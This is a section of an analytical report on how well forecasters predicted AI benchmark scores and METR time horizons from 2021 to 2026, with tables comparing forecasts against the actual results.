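Reinforcement learning of this kind should help most with mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a program can check, because developers can easily create large numbers of rewards for them. OpenAI's first results for o1 broadly fit this expectation. The table gives o1's single-answer scores on tests with definite answers. The last column shows the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed, which makes comparisons between tests with different starting scores fairer.

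| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 87% |
| GPQA, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| GPQA, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 23% |
| GPQA, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |

On open-ended requests, people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

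However, checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. The biology and physics questions in GPQA are equally easy to mark, yet o1 removed four times as large a share of the errors in physics as in biology. This is probably because physics questions more often require long calculations, while biology questions depend more on facts that reasoning can't supply. OpenAI did not disclose what it trained o1 on, so the difference could also come from the choice of training problems.

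Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better controlled. Training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics scores, and adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming scores. Effects on other tasks were hard to predict, as the same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many of them. These results suggest that gains will be largest on tasks similar to those used in training. They don't isolate the effect of automatic checking, because that would require comparing equal amounts of training on tasks that a program can mark and tasks that need human judgement.

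## Dated forecasts of test scores and how they turned out

Finnveden's 2020 curves predict a test score from an amount of compute, but not when anyone will pay for that much compute. A forecaster who also names a date has to guess how much developers will spend, what new methods they will find and which results they will publish. All of these guesses affect the forecast's error, but anyone can check the forecast once the date arrives.

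### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the tests were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems the group had released. The other two were vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in video clips, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can recognise images altered to cause mistakes.

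| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Entrants also gave a probability for each range of scores. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails, where entrants had put almost no probability.

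The MATH record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the forecasts' target date. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if it had been scored a day earlier. Because one release can move a record by tens of points, the size of this error was partly luck. But the entrants were also wrong about MMLU, and Minerva had already roughly reached the MATH score of just over 50% that they expected for 2025.

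The forecasters had little data to extrapolate from. According to a reader's comment on Steinhardt's post, the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-2 scored below 15% in nearly every subject. Scores that low could have meant that models were years from solving such problems or that nobody had yet tried the right method. The reader suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new tests. On LAMBADA, for example, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

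Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range entrants could give. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result without this limit, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above it.

Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a 2026 MATH forecast with no limit on the range. Minerva's score reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. More knowledge of the field would not have helped much either. Steinhardt had publicly called the contest's 2025 MATH forecast surprisingly high, and thought that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less progress.

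Forecasts for June 2023 were better. By then, the MATH record was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups of forecasters and ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus first, just ahead of Steinhardt's forecasts from July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's entrants did worst. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022.

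The two groups in a separate tournament, AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on general questions), ranked between those two. The specialists did better than the superforecasters. Before Minerva appeared, the superforecasters had put only a 5% chance on the MATH record exceeding 55% in 2024, and it passed that level a year early. The ranking is weak evidence about who forecasts best because it rests on only two tests.

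A participant in both contests said they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. For outsiders, forecasting next year's record is therefore partly guessing at results that companies already have. The original forecast for MATH in 2025 was also far too low, since OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024.

### Extrapolating from release dates

Steinhardt's entrants could use any method. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six fixed formulas for predicting the best available score from either training compute or release date. Two predict the test score directly with an S-curve. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure.

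One measure of ability was Ruan and colleagues' first principal component, which is roughly an average over many tests. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers and choose the better one.

For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each formula to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square errors over six tests, in percentage points.

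| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute did when the forecast went through an intermediate measure of ability, probably because later models have better methods as well as more compute. The lowest root-mean-square error was somewhat above Owen's average error of 6 points for aggregate scores, though a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the average absolute error of the same forecasts. Some of the forecast periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

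Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast how AI agents would score on three tests in January 2026. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported bugs in real software. Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

An agent's score depends heavily on the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple program, while the same model solved 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned agents, except on RE-Bench, where they had no results for tuned agents. For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% for simple agents and 87% for highly tuned ones, and only the forecast for tuned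 agents is comparable with published records.

### The survey for 2025

At about the same time, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the record scores on five tests at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The next table compares the respondents' median forecasts with those of Pimpale and colleagues and with the results listed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OSWorld is a test of simple computer tasks, such as duplicating slides.

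| Test | Record when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The survey medians were very close on two tests and within 13 points on two more. The median for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. According to Epoch AI, many respondents expected companies to hold back high Cybench scores because they would attract scrutiny, while others judged by how hard the test looked and didn't extend the trend in its scores. Pimpale and colleagues extended a trend, but their forecast was still 16 points too low. They had noticed that few people had yet tried to build good agents for Cybench, so their data showed little of the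 improvement that better agents bring.

Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Respondents had reasoned that companies compete on this test and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. But across all of Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model, so a single model would have needed to solve practically all of those to reach either forecast. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was further off. It predicted a record of 85% by August, when the actual figure was about 75%, as a commenter pointed out in a thread by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

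Pimpale and colleagues' central estimate was that agents would match the experts on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed that level by the end of 2025, near the early end of the range, though their score of 1.13 is uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. The researchers had warned that their forecasts could be too low because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era.

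OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and some respondents answered knowing that the FrontierMath record had jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast of 40%, which proved accurate, was therefore not based entirely on the 2% record. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. That half did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later.

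### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". About a month later, OpenAI reported a score for o3 that Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called far better than the team had expected so soon.

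Epoch AI launched a still harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tao had not specified a score or an exact date, but he had made his remark less than two years earlier.

The odds of solving a Tier 4 problem rose nearly 800-fold in 14 months. The same rise would take almost eleven tenfold increases in compute on the hypothetical sigmoid used earlier, where one tenfold increase takes a score from 50% to 65%. No developer scaled up by nearly that much. A forecaster who assumed that Tier 4 scores would rise as gradually with scale as scores on the 2020 tests did would have expected Tier 4 to remain difficult for decades.

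A 5% score also does little to help forecasters choose a better slope, because only a few problems have been solved and they may be the easiest ones. Forecasters had the same problem with MATH in 2021. By contrast, respondents who saw o3's 24% score on the original FrontierMath set knew that scores had started to rise steeply.

### Measuring ability in hours

Because models quickly approach the maximum score on individual tests, many forecasters now extrapolate a quantity with no upper limit. In 2025 METR introduced one such quantity, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

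METR first times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.58. By the same formula, Opus 4.5 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard because an agent that fails half the time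 is not reliable. The two standards can also show different rates of progress. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, so Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% horizon but lengthened the 80% horizon by only two minutes.

The next table uses the rounded horizons in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column shows the horizon's doubling time since the model in the row above.

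| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Fits to more models show a similar change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a tenfold rise per year for recent models, or a doubling every 110 days. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, the historical rate gives a forecast of about 10 hours for August 2026, the 2025 rate gives about 20 and the tenfold yearly rate gives about 30.

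This trend over time has no term for compute or loss. It will continue only if whatever has driven it continues at the same pace. The LessWrong post with the tenfold figure predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute, but a trend based on dates can't show when that will happen.

Some forecasters also expected the trend to bend upward. Greenblatt thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but the actual figure was a little over 2 hours. A commenter in tdo's thread read a 4-hour horizon at 80% success for the end of 2025 from one of the curves in *AI 2027*, and doubted that any model would come close. None did that year, but METR measured 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview a few months later.

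### Why the horizon has become harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November 2026 update for METR that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The difficulty had been growing all year. METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, which requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete some of the hardest ones. Lee notes that the model's 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Depending on the true value, the horizon has been doubling as slowly as every eight months or as quickly as every six weeks since GPT-5.

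Marcus replies that models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if the standard is 80% or 95% success. That is true, but a high standard is sensitive to defects in the tasks. If 5% of the tasks are impossible because of a fault, a model can reach 95% only by solving all the others.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for models already tested. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but anyone scoring a forecast still has to decide which version to use.

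Longer tasks also tend to be less clear-cut. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged between its tasks and real ones. A program can grade every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Witkin concludes that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This is too strong, since models with longer horizons also get more research work done at OpenAI, but the amount of work has not risen at the same rate as the horizon.

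METR's November update added much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on tasks that a program can check remained exponential.

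METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved training speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

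### Test scores and real work

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks set by OpenAI staff that the company's agents completed unaided. The last two columns of the table are roughly calculated from those shares with METR's formula, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| Month (2026) | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied horizon at 50% | Implied horizon at 80% |
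|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents' success rates varied widely by the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports the same post's success rates for broader categories, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

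Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such data contradict the extrapolated horizons. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Forecasters often estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of about five points has corresponded to each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Naam finds those estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's, and *AI 2027*'s original projection more than 100 times too long. The gap is also growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either projection.

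Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates concern its own researchers' work. METR had estimated that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If specialists are ten times faster, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from a factor of 33 to about 3, which is less than two doublings. If they are only three times faster, it shrinks to a factor of 11.

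Naam's claim about slow growth depends more on the choice of the 80% horizon. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes in seven months, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent trend and about as fast as the 2024 trend. The 80% figures are also less certain here, since both are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation.

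Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. The success rate understates progress if they hand over harder tasks and overstates it if they hand over easier ones. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect different choices of task, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Success rates on a fixed set of real assignments would show whether the reported rate understates or overstates progress, but nobody has published them.

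OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In that month's edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Because the definition sets no success rate, this result is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but it is also hard to judge whether the goal was met.

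Revenue is evidence that models are improving at more than tests. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Agents can evidently be worth paying for even when they succeed well under 80% of the time, at least where someone can easily check their work.

### Which way the errors ran

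The 2021 contest, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the best agents and the AI Digest survey contain twelve forecasts of record scores that can be judged too high or too low, and nine were too low. The twelve are not independent, because the last two sources cover some of the same tests in the same year, and two of the nine missed by very little. But nearly all the large misses were forecasts that were too low. The record on MATH was 38 points above its forecast and the record on Cybench was 16 to 20 points above, while the largest known miss in the other direction was 7 points, on SWE-bench Verified.

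Forecasts were most often too low for tasks that had checkable answers and that models had only begun to solve, such as competition mathematics and hacking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Forecasts have been too high for models' resistance to deliberately altered images, for a test whose remaining problems were hard or faulty, and for the length of real-world tasks that agents can finish reliably. AI Digest's respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

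Adding a fixed allowance for surprise would therefore improve some forecasts and worsen others. Experience with past errors hasn't reliably prevented new ones either. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 participants in the survey for 2025 and published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. By early March, her end-of-year forecast for METR's 50% horizon already looked much too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. With five months left, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she had come to think this forecast had failed too, but that the case was less clear on closer inspection.
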